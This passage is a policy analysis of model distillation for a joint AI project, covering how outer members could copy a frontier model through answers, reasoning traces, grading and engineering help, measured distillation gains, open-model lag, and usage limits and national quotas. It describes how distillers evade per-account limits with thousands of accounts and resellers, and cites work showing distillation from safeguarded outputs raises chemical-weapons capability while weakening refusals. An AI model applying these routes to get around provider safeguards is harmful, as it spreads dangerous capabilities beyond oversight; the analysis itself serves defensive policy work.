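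A stored program contains the result of the teacher's work but little of how the teacher got there. The correct booking program takes the larger of two end times. A reasoning trace might also show that the teacher arrived at this step by asking what happens if one booking lies inside another. A student that learns to ask such questions can use them on tasks unrelated to bookings. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* warns that extracting reasoning traces can reveal information withheld from the final answer. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports an OpenAI test in which students trained on exact traces did better than students trained on summaries.

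The trace goes into the same row of the fine-tuning set, between the task and the program, and makes the row much longer. Lambert compares some well-known public datasets in the 2026 lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*. Stanford Alpaca, from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 190 per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt.

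Providers hide full traces, so an owner who wants them has to find a substitute. According to Anthropic's February report, DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out reasoning that could have produced them. This newly written reasoning may leave out the false starts and corrections of the original, but it is still step-by-step text to train on. Lambert notes that developers have also turned more often to open models, because anyone with the weights can read the whole trace. An outer member could do the same, so hiding the project's traces protects only the abilities that open models lack.

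### Why the student must make its own attempts

After fine-tuning, the member moves on to reinforcement learning. It gives the student a task and has it write eight programs of its own. Suppose two pass the tests and score 1, while six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25. A common method compares each attempt with this average, which gives each passing program an advantage A of +0.75 and each failing one −0.25. The student's weights then move in the direction

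g = (1/8) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ ln q(yᵢ | x)

where x is the task, yᵢ is the i-th attempt, q is the probability the student gives to it, and ∇ ln q is the change in the weights that would make the attempt more probable. The two passing programs become more probable and the six failing ones less so. The updated student then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

This takes a lot of computing. With 10,000 tasks, eight attempts at each and 5,000 tokens per attempt, the student has to generate 400 million tokens in each pass through the tasks. The member might hope to avoid that computing by instead scoring the correct programs it already has from the project's model.

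But the teacher's programs don't contain the student's mistakes. If the student usually forgets to sort the bookings and the teacher never forgets, scoring the teacher's programs gives no direct signal against that error. If all the teacher's programs pass, their advantages are zero and the student learns nothing.

The formula also assumes that the attempts come from the student. To use the teacher's programs correctly, the member would have to weight each one by the student's probability of writing it divided by the teacher's. This ratio becomes useless over a long program. If the student gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability only 1% lower than the teacher does, the ratio is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Most programs would get almost no weight, and a few unusual ones would get most of it. An API customer usually couldn't calculate the ratio anyway, because it requires the teacher's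 probabilities.

Copying has a related weakness, which Lambert calls exposure bias. The student is fine-tuned to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own. One slightly wrong line puts it in a situation it has never trained on, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Lambert cites an older analysis of imitation learning in which the total error can grow with the square of the length, so doubling the length can quadruple the error. When the learner practises on its own attempts and an expert corrects them, the error grows only in proportion to length. Lambert cautions that for language models this is more of an analogy than a strict result.

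On-policy distillation is a cheaper way to correct a student on its own attempts. The student writes, and the teacher's probabilities provide a score for every token, which gives far more information than one pass or fail for the whole program. But the method requires the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, and normally a student and teacher that divide text into the same tokens. Lambert gives the need for matching tokens as part of the reason the method works well inside a laboratory's own family of models. A project that sells only text would already be withholding the probabilities, so the outer member would have to pay for ordinary reinforcement learning.

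### Grades, tasks and cleaner data

Tests can score a booking program but not a legal summary or the clarity of an explanation. To score those, the owner can send the student's attempts to a stronger model with a rubric, a list of grading criteria. DeepSeek's requests in February included this kind of grading. Anthropic describes it as using Claude as a reward model, the part of a reinforcement-learning system that supplies the scores.

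Lambert, in Interconnects, thinks it extremely unlikely that these grades went straight into a training run, because DeepSeek had spread its access over so many accounts. The size of the campaign supports his view. The run described above would need 80,000 grades for each pass through the tasks, so DeepSeek's total of about 150,000 exchanges would not have covered two passes.

An owner can get round this by buying grades in advance and training its own reward model to predict them. The usual method takes pairs of answers, y⁺ and y⁻, of which the teacher preferred the first, and minimises

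L = −ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the reward model gives the preferred answer 2 points and the other 1, the loss is 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards the teacher's preference. *RM-Distiller* (2026) extends this by having a strong model improve answers and write new ones as well as score them. It reports better reward models, both on benchmarks and when researchers used them to train other models.

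Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs between $1 and more than $10, while one from a model costs less than a cent. At those prices, 100,000 judgements would cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a model. Models can judge inconsistently and tend to favour their own writing, and a student model trained on their scores may pick up those preferences. But a developer who trains a reward model on these judgements keeps it, and can use it to grade millions more attempts after the provider has closed the account.

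Reinforcement learning also uses up tasks. If the student passes all eight attempts at a task, or fails all eight, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from it. As the student improves, it passes every attempt at more of its old tasks, and the owner has to find harder ones. A strong model can write harder tasks, such as bookings across several rooms or in different time zones, along with their tests. Anthropic says that distillers sometimes want tens of thousands of unique tasks for this purpose.

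For more realistic work, the owner needs a test environment, which is a copy of the files and tools a programmer would have. Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct such environments from records of conversations between developers and a model, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A student can then attempt the same job many times while a program checks the outcome. The student doesn't need to see the teacher's solution, so it isn't limited to copying the teacher's approach. The owner must provide machines to run the environments and must also check the tests, because a student will learn to pass a faulty test as readily as a good one.

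Cleaning data is even less conspicuous. Besides cleaning up harvested reasoning, Zhipu used Claude to score and filter its training data. A member with ten million old forum posts about programming could have a model discard the ones whose code doesn't work and rewrite the rest as clear questions and answers. The raw material belongs to the member, and much of the work is editing. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks most distillation is of this fairly benign kind, in which a developer uses many tokens to process existing data and get a few good tokens. He adds that many APIs can do it, although one tends to be best. A project that refused this work would therefore often just send the member to another provider.

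### The model as engineer

Somebody also has to write the software that runs the eight attempts in parallel, stops a faulty program from crashing the machine, collects the scores and updates the weights. A strong model can write much of it. NSA, CISA and FBI allege in their September advisory that MiniMax used Claude Code to generate, analyse and refine code for its internal software. According to Anthropic's September report, Alibaba used Claude in its research on model architecture, the basic design of a model.

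Here the owner keeps the results of experiments and working software. This is research labour rather than distillation as usually defined, because no student model has to train on the teacher's text. How much it matters depends on how much research a model can do.

Laboratories now use their own models for a considerable amount of research work. In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

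OpenAI's figures from November are more uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of difficult coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. So an agent that can sometimes do several days' work still fails about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and a researcher has to notice when it does.

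AI systems that do research and development already seem to be speeding up AI progress considerably. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI doing research and development probably caused most of the acceleration.

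An outer member could not expect the same benefit from the same model. Anthropic and OpenAI have expert staff to direct the agents, large computing clusters for the experiments and years of internal code to build on. They may also use stronger models than they sell. The research agents are also expensive to run. According to Udinmwen, some OpenAI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on computing for coding agents.

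Carrying out research is also easier for these models than coming up with new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave recent frontier models the problem behind a training technique that people had published too recently for the models to have seen. The technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the improvement that the human technique did. These are early results from October on a single technique, and they may not hold for long because models are improving so fast. Still, they suggest that an outer member could get much more help with building and testing a known method than with discovering a new one.

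### What the tier can still withhold

An outer member can use answers and reasoning traces to copy a model's abilities. It can also use the model for grading, task-writing, data cleaning and engineering, which would otherwise require skilled people. An output-only tier withholds the project's weights and methods, but it provides a growing share of the work needed to make new ones.

The project could try to forbid this work and allow everything else, but the requests look like ordinary use. In February, Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt it had seen, in which the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt, and it became suspicious only because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times.

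Engineering requests need not repeat. A hospital training a model to read scans and a laboratory building a frontier model will both ask for help with loading data and restarting crashed training runs. The provider may see only part of either project. Refusing all machine learning work would deny members much of what they joined for, and they could still describe many of the same problems as general programming.

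Toner divides the inputs to a model into algorithms, data and hardware, and places distillation mainly under data. Copied answers belong there, but engineering help also supplies part of what Toner counts as algorithms, the practical know-how of making a training run work. Outputs can't supply hardware, so a member with few chips would gain software that it can't run at scale. A member with a large data centre and a small research staff would benefit more, because engineering know-how is what it lacks most. Limiting access to chips is therefore a more dependable barrier than any restriction on what members may ask, at least against members that don't already have them.

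The core members could still keep their lead, because they would have the same model, probably sooner and with fewer limits, and it would speed up their research too. But MacAskill wants the lead so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments. If the core members paused their own research but kept giving outer members access to the model, an outer member with enough chips could continue its research, using the model for much of the work. To make a pause effective, the project would have to restrict outer members' use of the model for AI research at the same time, so it would need a way to recognise that use before the pause began.

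## Estimating how much a competitor gains

How much a company can improve its model using answers from another company's model depends on what its own model could do beforehand, which questions it asked, and what training follows. Researchers have measured this improvement in small experiments since 2023, mostly using answers from models they were free to copy. Nobody has published a measurement for the accused Chinese companies, so estimates of their gains rest on those experiments, the amount of text they took, and how closely their models follow the American ones.

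### From copied style to copied skill

In March 2023 a group at Stanford made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on 52,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. The answers cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. Five of the researchers compared replies from Alpaca and the OpenAI model without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

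Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such imitations more thoroughly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitations' replies to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests with right and wrong answers, more imitation data closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the data covered directly. The imitations had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than collecting more answers.

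By 2025 the open models that students start from were much better, and the results changed. For *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 problems from a pool of 59,000 and got reasoning traces for them from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these traces, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition math problems, the student's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the researchers also made it generate a longer reasoning trace before answering, compared with 60% for the teacher.

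Training on all 59,000 problems gave 53.3%, one more correct answer than training on the selected 1,000. Training on 1,000 random problems gave only 36.7%. The test has 30 questions, so small differences mean little. But the overall pattern is hard to explain if the student was learning mathematics from the traces, because a thousand worked problems contain too little of it. More likely, Qwen had already learned the mathematics in pretraining, and the traces taught it to work through a problem slowly and check its work. The traces matter less for programming, where the answer itself shows the method. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) found that removing the reasoning from a teacher's answers cut a student's mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not lower its coding score.

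DeepSeek's R1 paper compared distillation with reinforcement learning, the main alternative. Its researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, and separately trained the same base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and 57.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0% and 40.2%, and R1 itself scored 79.8% and 65.9%. The researchers concluded that a small model gains more from a strong teacher than from its own reinforcement learning, and with less computation, but that going beyond the best existing models would still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

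This is probably the best evidence that distillation can save a developer a lot of work, but it includes only one reinforcement-learning run, and another developer might have gotten better results. In March 2025 Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that relied heavily on reinforcement learning, and reported a score of 79.5% on the same mathematics test. Alibaba did not disclose where the examples for its initial fine-tuning came from, so QwQ may also have learned partly from a teacher model.

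### Distilling agents that write software

The companies Anthropic accused mostly wanted a newer skill, agentic coding. An agent that repairs software reads a project's files, runs commands, edits code and tests the result, often over a hundred turns. The record of one such job is called a trajectory, and developers can train a model on it as they would on any other example answer. The usual benchmark for this skill is SWE-bench, which gives the agent real bug reports from open-source projects and runs each project's own tests to check whether the agent has fixed the bug.

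*Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig et al., 2026), an NVIDIA project, collected 207,489 trajectories from two Chinese open-weight models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, and fine-tuned several versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. A version with no special training in programming improved from 22.0% to 56.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python problems. A version that Alibaba had already trained for programming improved from 51.6% to 61.7%.

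To compare experiments with different starting points, researchers often calculate what share of the gap between student and teacher the training closed:

share = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

For the first student this is (56.0 − 22.0) / (72.0 − 22.0), or 68%, with Qwen3.5-122B as the teacher.

| Experiment | Test | Before | After | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
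|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s1*, without longer thinking | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 70% |
| Ahmad and colleagues, general student | SWE-bench Verified | 22.0% | 56.0% | 72.0% | 68% |
| Ahmad and colleagues, programming student | SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.5% | 57.1% | 68.3% | 68% |
| Ahmad and colleagues, programming student | SWE-bench Verified | 51.6% | 61.7% | 72.0% | 50% |
| Ahmad and colleagues, programming student | SWE-bench Pro | 28.4% | 36.8% | 53.6% | 33% |

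The shares are approximate because the agents did not all run inside the same software. The programming student also learned from both teachers, and its share on SWE-bench Verified falls to 35% when measured against the stronger one, MiniMax-M2.5. The last row is still relevant to concerns about a competitor near the frontier, because SWE-bench Pro is the hardest of the three programming tests and the student closed only a third of the gap on it, even to the weaker teacher.

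Collecting more trajectories helps less than one might expect. Ahmad and colleagues compared their general student, which they say used 24,000 trajectories from 4,500 code changes, with a rival that used about 71,000 from 25,000 changes. On their own testing setup, the rival scored 59.2%, about three points more than the student. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) kept the teacher and the training method fixed and varied how the researchers built the trajectories. Spending the same computing on four times as many extra attempts by the teacher did not make up for less careful construction. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) reports relative improvements of up to 63% on SWE-bench Verified from small, carefully chosen sets. A rise from 19% to 31%, for example, would be a 63% improvement.

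The student's owner can therefore train it on few examples, but may still need many chips. *SWE-Trail* (2026) trained on just 1,500 trajectories, five for each of 300 problems. Its main student had 124 billion parameters, and fine-tuning it took 128 NVIDIA H800 chips.

Students that are already well trained gain less. *SWE-OPD* (2026) used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to teach a 9-billion-parameter one to solve programming problems, through on-policy distillation, a method normally closed to API customers. The student started at 57.9% on SWE-bench Verified and gained 2.6 or 3.8 points, depending on the variant of the method. It gained between 2.0 and 3.5 points on the other two tests.

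None of these students overtook its teacher, but a student can. Suppose the teacher solves a type of problem in 30% of its attempts. If the student's owner asks for eight attempts at each problem and keeps any that passes the tests, it gets a correct solution to 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, of the problems, assuming the attempts are independent. The student then trains on correct solutions to far more problems than the teacher solves in a single attempt. A strong base model also helps. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2, and GPT-4 became far more accurate than that model.

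A joint project therefore cannot assume that an outer member's model will stay behind its own, although answers alone would not put the outer member's model ahead.

### Abilities the customer did not ask about

In its September report, Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in programming, reasoning and agent work from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The 2025 and 2026 experiments make this easy to believe. Anthropic also says a distilled model can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or cyberattacks even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. It gives no method or figures for either finding.

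*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published test. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, fine-tuned open models on a frontier model's answers to harmless questions in a field close to a dangerous one, then tested them on eight chemical weapons tasks. Fine-tuning closed about 39% of the gap between Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards bypassed. Training on more answers, or on answers from a stronger model, produced larger gains. A model graded the results, and on a sample of paired answers it agreed with human experts 88% of the time about which was better.

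But the gains were much smaller when the researchers used answers about general science or engineering. That supports only part of Anthropic's claim. A student model can improve at similar tasks missing from its training data, but these results give little reason to think that a million programming answers would teach it much about chemistry. Reasoning traces from a 2026 model might improve a student on a wider range of tasks than finished answers from a 2024 model would, and Anthropic may have data showing this.

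Refusing dangerous questions in an output-only tier would therefore slow the spread of a dangerous ability but not stop it. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that training on openly harmful answers worked better than training on harmless ones, so the refusals did have some effect.

Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a distilled model. The chemistry experiment can't confirm this, because it used student models whose refusals had already been removed. The claim is almost certainly true of safeguards that are separate programs for screening requests and answers, because these run on the provider's computers and a student that trains on the answers never receives them.

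A student will, however, copy its teacher's own habit of refusing if the training data contains refusals. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, partly because they learned to decline as ChatGPT did. A company collecting programming solutions would see few refusals and could delete those it saw. Fine-tuning can also damage the safeguards a student already has. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, found that training on harmless data, including the Alpaca set, made Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo more willing to answer harmful requests. The student will therefore probably have weaker safeguards than its teacher unless its owner adds new ones. A project could make outer members promise to add safeguards, but it would have to test their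 models to know whether they had.

### The tokens taken and what they would cost

When Anthropic published its first counts in February, Lambert estimated in Interconnects how much text they represented. MiniMax and Moonshot together made about 16.4 million exchanges, which at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each comes to 164 to 410 billion tokens. Lambert compared this with the 20 billion tokens in the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, and thought a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. He concluded that the two companies had taken enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of their training.

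The estimate depends heavily on what an exchange contains. An agent makes a separate request at every turn, and its software usually resends the whole history of the job each time, so most of the tokens in an exchange are old text and the model adds few new ones. The agents that Ahmad and colleagues recorded wrote 234 to 313 tokens per turn on average, and took between 58 and 131 turns to finish a job.

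Anthropic said in February that both companies wanted agent skills. If all 16.4 million exchanges were turns like these, they contained about 4 to 5 billion tokens of new text, a quarter or less of Olmo 3's set. They would make up between 125,000 and 280,000 complete trajectories, about the size of NVIDIA's collection. Claude may well have written more per turn, and some exchanges were surely single long answers, so the true amount of text probably lies between this estimate and Lambert's.

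When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output. At those rates the two companies' exchanges would have cost:

| What the 16.4 million exchanges contained | New text | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers, 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each | 164–410 billion tokens | $4.1–10.3 million |
| Agent turns of the same total length, about 270 tokens of it new | 4.4 billion tokens | $0.9–2.1 million |

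The companies probably paid less. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese developers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them, and Anthropic says that proxy services use stolen cards and keys.

Epoch AI's estimates of the computation used to train frontier models give a rough idea of what the training cost. An H100, a common NVIDIA chip, performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at 40% of its top speed. DeepSeek assumed $2 per chip-hour when it calculated its $5.6 million training cost for V3. On those assumptions, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, cost about $8 million to train, GPT-5 about $90 million and xAI's Grok 4 about $700 million. Epoch AI calls its computation estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. Each cost covers one successful run and excludes salaries, failed runs and all earlier research.

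At Lambert's highest figure, the answers would thus have cost slightly more than Kimi K2.5's training run, but only about a ninth as much as GPT-5's and 1.5% as much as Grok 4's. Including that cost could roughly double the apparent cost of a cheap Chinese model, which gives some support to the agencies' complaint that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is misleading. The price would hardly deter a government. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges between May and July would have cost between $8 million and $94 million under the same range of assumptions.

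These sums do not show that the buyer got the teacher's abilities at a discount of 90% or more, because a new model needs more than answers.

### The disagreement over how much distillation matters

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of the accused companies' development and said that it gave them significantly shorter timelines and lower costs. In April, the White House memo said that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Defense One (2026) quotes it. These claims could both be true, since a company might rely on distillation for most of its progress and still end up with an inferior copy. But to judge what access to its model is worth, a project needs to know how much worse the companies' models would have been without it, and neither document estimates that.

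Lambert calls the benefit "very jagged". A laboratory that has no good training system for some skill can get a massive boost from a leader's answers, but the gain may be slight elsewhere. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. Even for the larger campaigns, he would not call distillation a crucial factor in the companies' later training, or expect it to noticeably change how far they lag behind, mainly because they must still run reinforcement learning themselves. He adds that Chinese laboratories' published research shows they do this very well.

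The experiments fit this account better than the agencies' account. Student models that started far behind made large gains, while well-trained ones gained a few points. Models from laboratories like Moonshot or Alibaba resemble the well-trained students in most areas and the weaker ones in skills that have just appeared at the frontier. Lambert thought Claude Opus 4.6 was worth copying in February because it was the best model for use as an agent, and he expected other models to narrow the gap within months.

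His view of the small campaign is less well supported. *s1* got most of its gain from 1,000 examples, so 150,000 well-chosen ones could matter a lot for one narrow skill, even if they are a tiny part of a training set. He was also writing before Anthropic's September counts, in which Alibaba alone made nine times as many exchanges as the total he had considered, and DeepSeek made about 80 times as many as in February. That volume suggests the companies expected a benefit, though some of the traffic was engineering work and some only cleaned up data they already had.

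### The gap between open and closed models

Another way to estimate the gain is to look at how far the accused companies' models lag behind the American ones. Most of these companies publish their models' weights, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough measure of this lag. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index and finds that the best open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. In an earlier version of the analysis, it estimated the lag at three months.

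*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open and closed models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No open model had overtaken it by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind at its release.

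Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on METR's data on how long a task models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on nine public tests and eight to ten months on eight tests whose questions are secret. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so open models may be further behind than those tests suggest. Lambert also thinks that the way Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks makes them look a bit closer than they are.

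The lag was already short before the distillation campaigns grew. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, 71 days behind, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, 130 days behind. Anthropic's counts rose more than tenfold between its February and September reports, and Kimi K3, released in July, was still 95 days behind. The lag alone does not show whether distillation contributes little or whether it kept the Chinese companies from falling further behind as American laboratories bought far more chips.

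A high score from little computing also doesn't prove that a company copied. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2 took a fifth of the computing used for the original GPT-4, and gives it a score of 146 against GPT-4's 126. But methods improved in the two and a half years between the two models, and many of the improvements were published. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b allow a closer comparison, because both are open models that came out within two weeks of each other in summer 2025 and took nearly the same computing. Qwen3-235B scored 146 and gpt-oss-120b scored 141, even though OpenAI could learn from its own frontier models as much as it liked. The margins of error overlap, and OpenAI may have held its open model back on purpose, but the comparison shows that one can infer little from efficiency alone.

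Cybersecurity illustrates how hard this gain is to estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks Zhipu's GLM-5.3 first among open models on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. Anthropic says that before releasing the model, Zhipu ran a campaign to distil those same skills from another American laboratory's best model. That may be why GLM-5.3 leads the open models, but it is still six to seven months behind the closed ones. This gap is larger than the average gap for general ability, perhaps because safeguards made the cyber skills harder to copy. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether distillation had a large effect or none.

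### An experiment that would separate the two

To find out what distillation adds, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the teacher. Kaunismaa and colleagues fine-tuned a weak model on a frontier model's answers and, as a control, on its own answers, to check how much of the gain came from the fine-tuning procedure itself. A test of what a laboratory gains would need the same control at a larger scale, and would have to continue through reinforcement learning, where a good laboratory might catch up without the teacher.

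The researchers would make three copies of one base model. They would fine-tune the first on its own answers, the second on answers from the best open model whose licence allows it, and the third on answers from the closed frontier model. All three would get the same problems, the same checks on the answers and the same budget, which would include the price of the closed model's answers. Each would then go through the same amount of reinforcement learning. R1's comparison instead used a distilled model that had no reinforcement learning and a model trained only with reinforcement learning.

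Suppose the base scores 50, and the three copies finish at 60, 64 and 66. The copy trained on the closed model's answers gained 16 points over the base. But the laboratory could have gained 10 of those points on its own and another 4 from a model anyone may use, so access to the closed model added 2 points. To estimate the time saved, the researchers would keep training the second copy until it also reached 66. If that took three more weeks on the laboratory's chips, the closed model's answers had saved the laboratory about three weeks.

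They would then remove access to the closed teacher and have all three copies help build a successor. If the third copy's advantage disappeared in the next generation, access to the teacher would have given the laboratory a better product for a while. If the advantage persisted or grew, access would have improved the laboratory's ability to develop models.

Anthropic or OpenAI could run this test today with its own model as the closed teacher and a published one as the student. The Chinese companies could run it too, but have little reason to publish the result. A joint project could run it before admitting any outer members, by giving an independent team the access, chips and staff that a capable member would have. The project would have to repeat it with each new model, because both its own model and the open alternatives would have improved.

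## Setting usage limits and tying accounts to real users

The simplest defence against distillation is to limit how many answers each customer can get from a frontier model. Providers already limit usage to allocate computing capacity and control costs, and a joint project could limit its outer members' usage in the same way. But limits only work if the provider knows which accounts belong to the same customer, and the accused companies spread their requests over thousands of accounts.

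Usage limits also hinder distillation less than they seem to. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes a distiller as having two budgets, the number of requests it can make and the number of different prompts it has available. Usage limits reduce only the first. A distiller with plenty of prompts can drop the least useful ones, so halving its requests removes less than half of their value as training data. In *s1*, for example, 1,000 of the 59,000 available problems produced most of the gain.

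### What each kind of limit can stop

The settings in this table are invented. A long answer here has 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, and an agent's turn adds about 270 tokens of new text, as in the earlier cost estimates. The spending row uses the list price of Claude Opus 4.6 and excludes input costs.

| Limit | Example setting | What it stops | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 60 per account | One account flooding the servers | 86,400 requests per account per day |
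| New tokens per day | 100,000 per account | Bulk collection through one account | 4 to 10 long answers, or about 370 agent turns, per account per day |
| Spending per month | $100 per account | Large bills, including those on a stolen card | 160 to 400 long answers per account |
| Total per organisation | 1 million requests a month | Extra use through accounts known to be linked | Any use through accounts not known to be linked |
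| Total per country | 20 million requests a day | Use above the agreed total | Any use below it |

A per-minute request limit does almost nothing against distillation. At 60 requests a minute, 35 accounts running day and night could make 3 million requests a day, about as many as Alibaba made at its peak. A daily token limit works better because it restricts how much text a distiller can collect. It should count only new text, because agents resend the history of a job as they work, and counting that history would cut off honest programmers early.

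Spending caps only work where customers pay for what they use, and many subscriptions have a flat price. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian describes resellers who split one $200 monthly subscription among several customers, because the same use would cost far more through the API.

### Dividing a campaign among accounts

Most of these limits apply to each account separately, so a distiller can get round them by opening more accounts. The table shows how low average use per account was in four of the reported campaigns. Anthropic gives most of the totals as approximate or minimum figures, so the averages are approximate too.

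| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
| Moonshot, relayed customers | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |

The agents that Ahmad and colleagues recorded made 58 to 131 requests per programming job. A programmer who gives an agent a single job therefore makes more requests that day than the average account did in three of these four cases. Even 860 requests amount to only 7 to 15 jobs, which is heavy but possible use for one day.

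If the provider had limited each account to 500 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed 6,000 accounts at its peak instead of 3,500, and Anthropic says Alibaba had another pool of nearly 5,000 at some point. A limit of 50 would have required 60,000 accounts, which might have been a serious obstacle, but it would also have cut off an honest programmer's agent before it finished one job. Any limit low enough to hinder a distiller makes the model much less useful to everyone else.

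### A quota for a whole country

A joint project might avoid this problem by setting one total limit for each outer member. All requests from people in that country would count towards the limit, however many accounts they opened.

As a hypothetical case, take a country where a million people use the model and each makes 20 requests a day. That comes to 20 million requests. Alibaba's campaign of 151 million exchanges over 92 days, the largest that Anthropic has reported, averaged 1.6 million a day, or about 8% of the country's ordinary use. The share depends on the number of users:

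| Users | Ordinary requests per day | Alibaba's average as a share of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 million | 82% |
| 1 million | 20 million | 8% |
| 10 million | 200 million | 0.8% |

The quota would seriously hinder such a campaign in the smallest of these countries but not in the largest, which is also more likely to have the chips and researchers to use the answers.

The quota also has to leave room for busy days. If the busiest day brings 25% more requests than the average, the project has to allow 25 million a day or refuse some of the public's requests. On an average day, 5 million requests would then go unused, three times what Alibaba needed. A single three-month quota would avoid this, but the project would have to predict total demand to within 8%, even though use might be growing quickly. Coding agents make the prediction harder. If one user in ten gave an agent one job a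 day, ordinary use would rise to between 26 and 33 million requests a day, and the campaign's share would fall to 5 or 6%.

A government could also deliberately reserve part of the quota for its own laboratory. If it reserved 8%, each citizen would have about 18 requests a day instead of 20, and few would notice.

A careful distiller would need far less than 8%. Ahmad and colleagues more than doubled a student model's programming score with 24,000 trajectories. Collecting that many would take between 1.4 and 3.1 million requests, which over the same 92 days is less than 0.2% of the country's ordinary use. Any quota that allows ordinary public use would also allow this.

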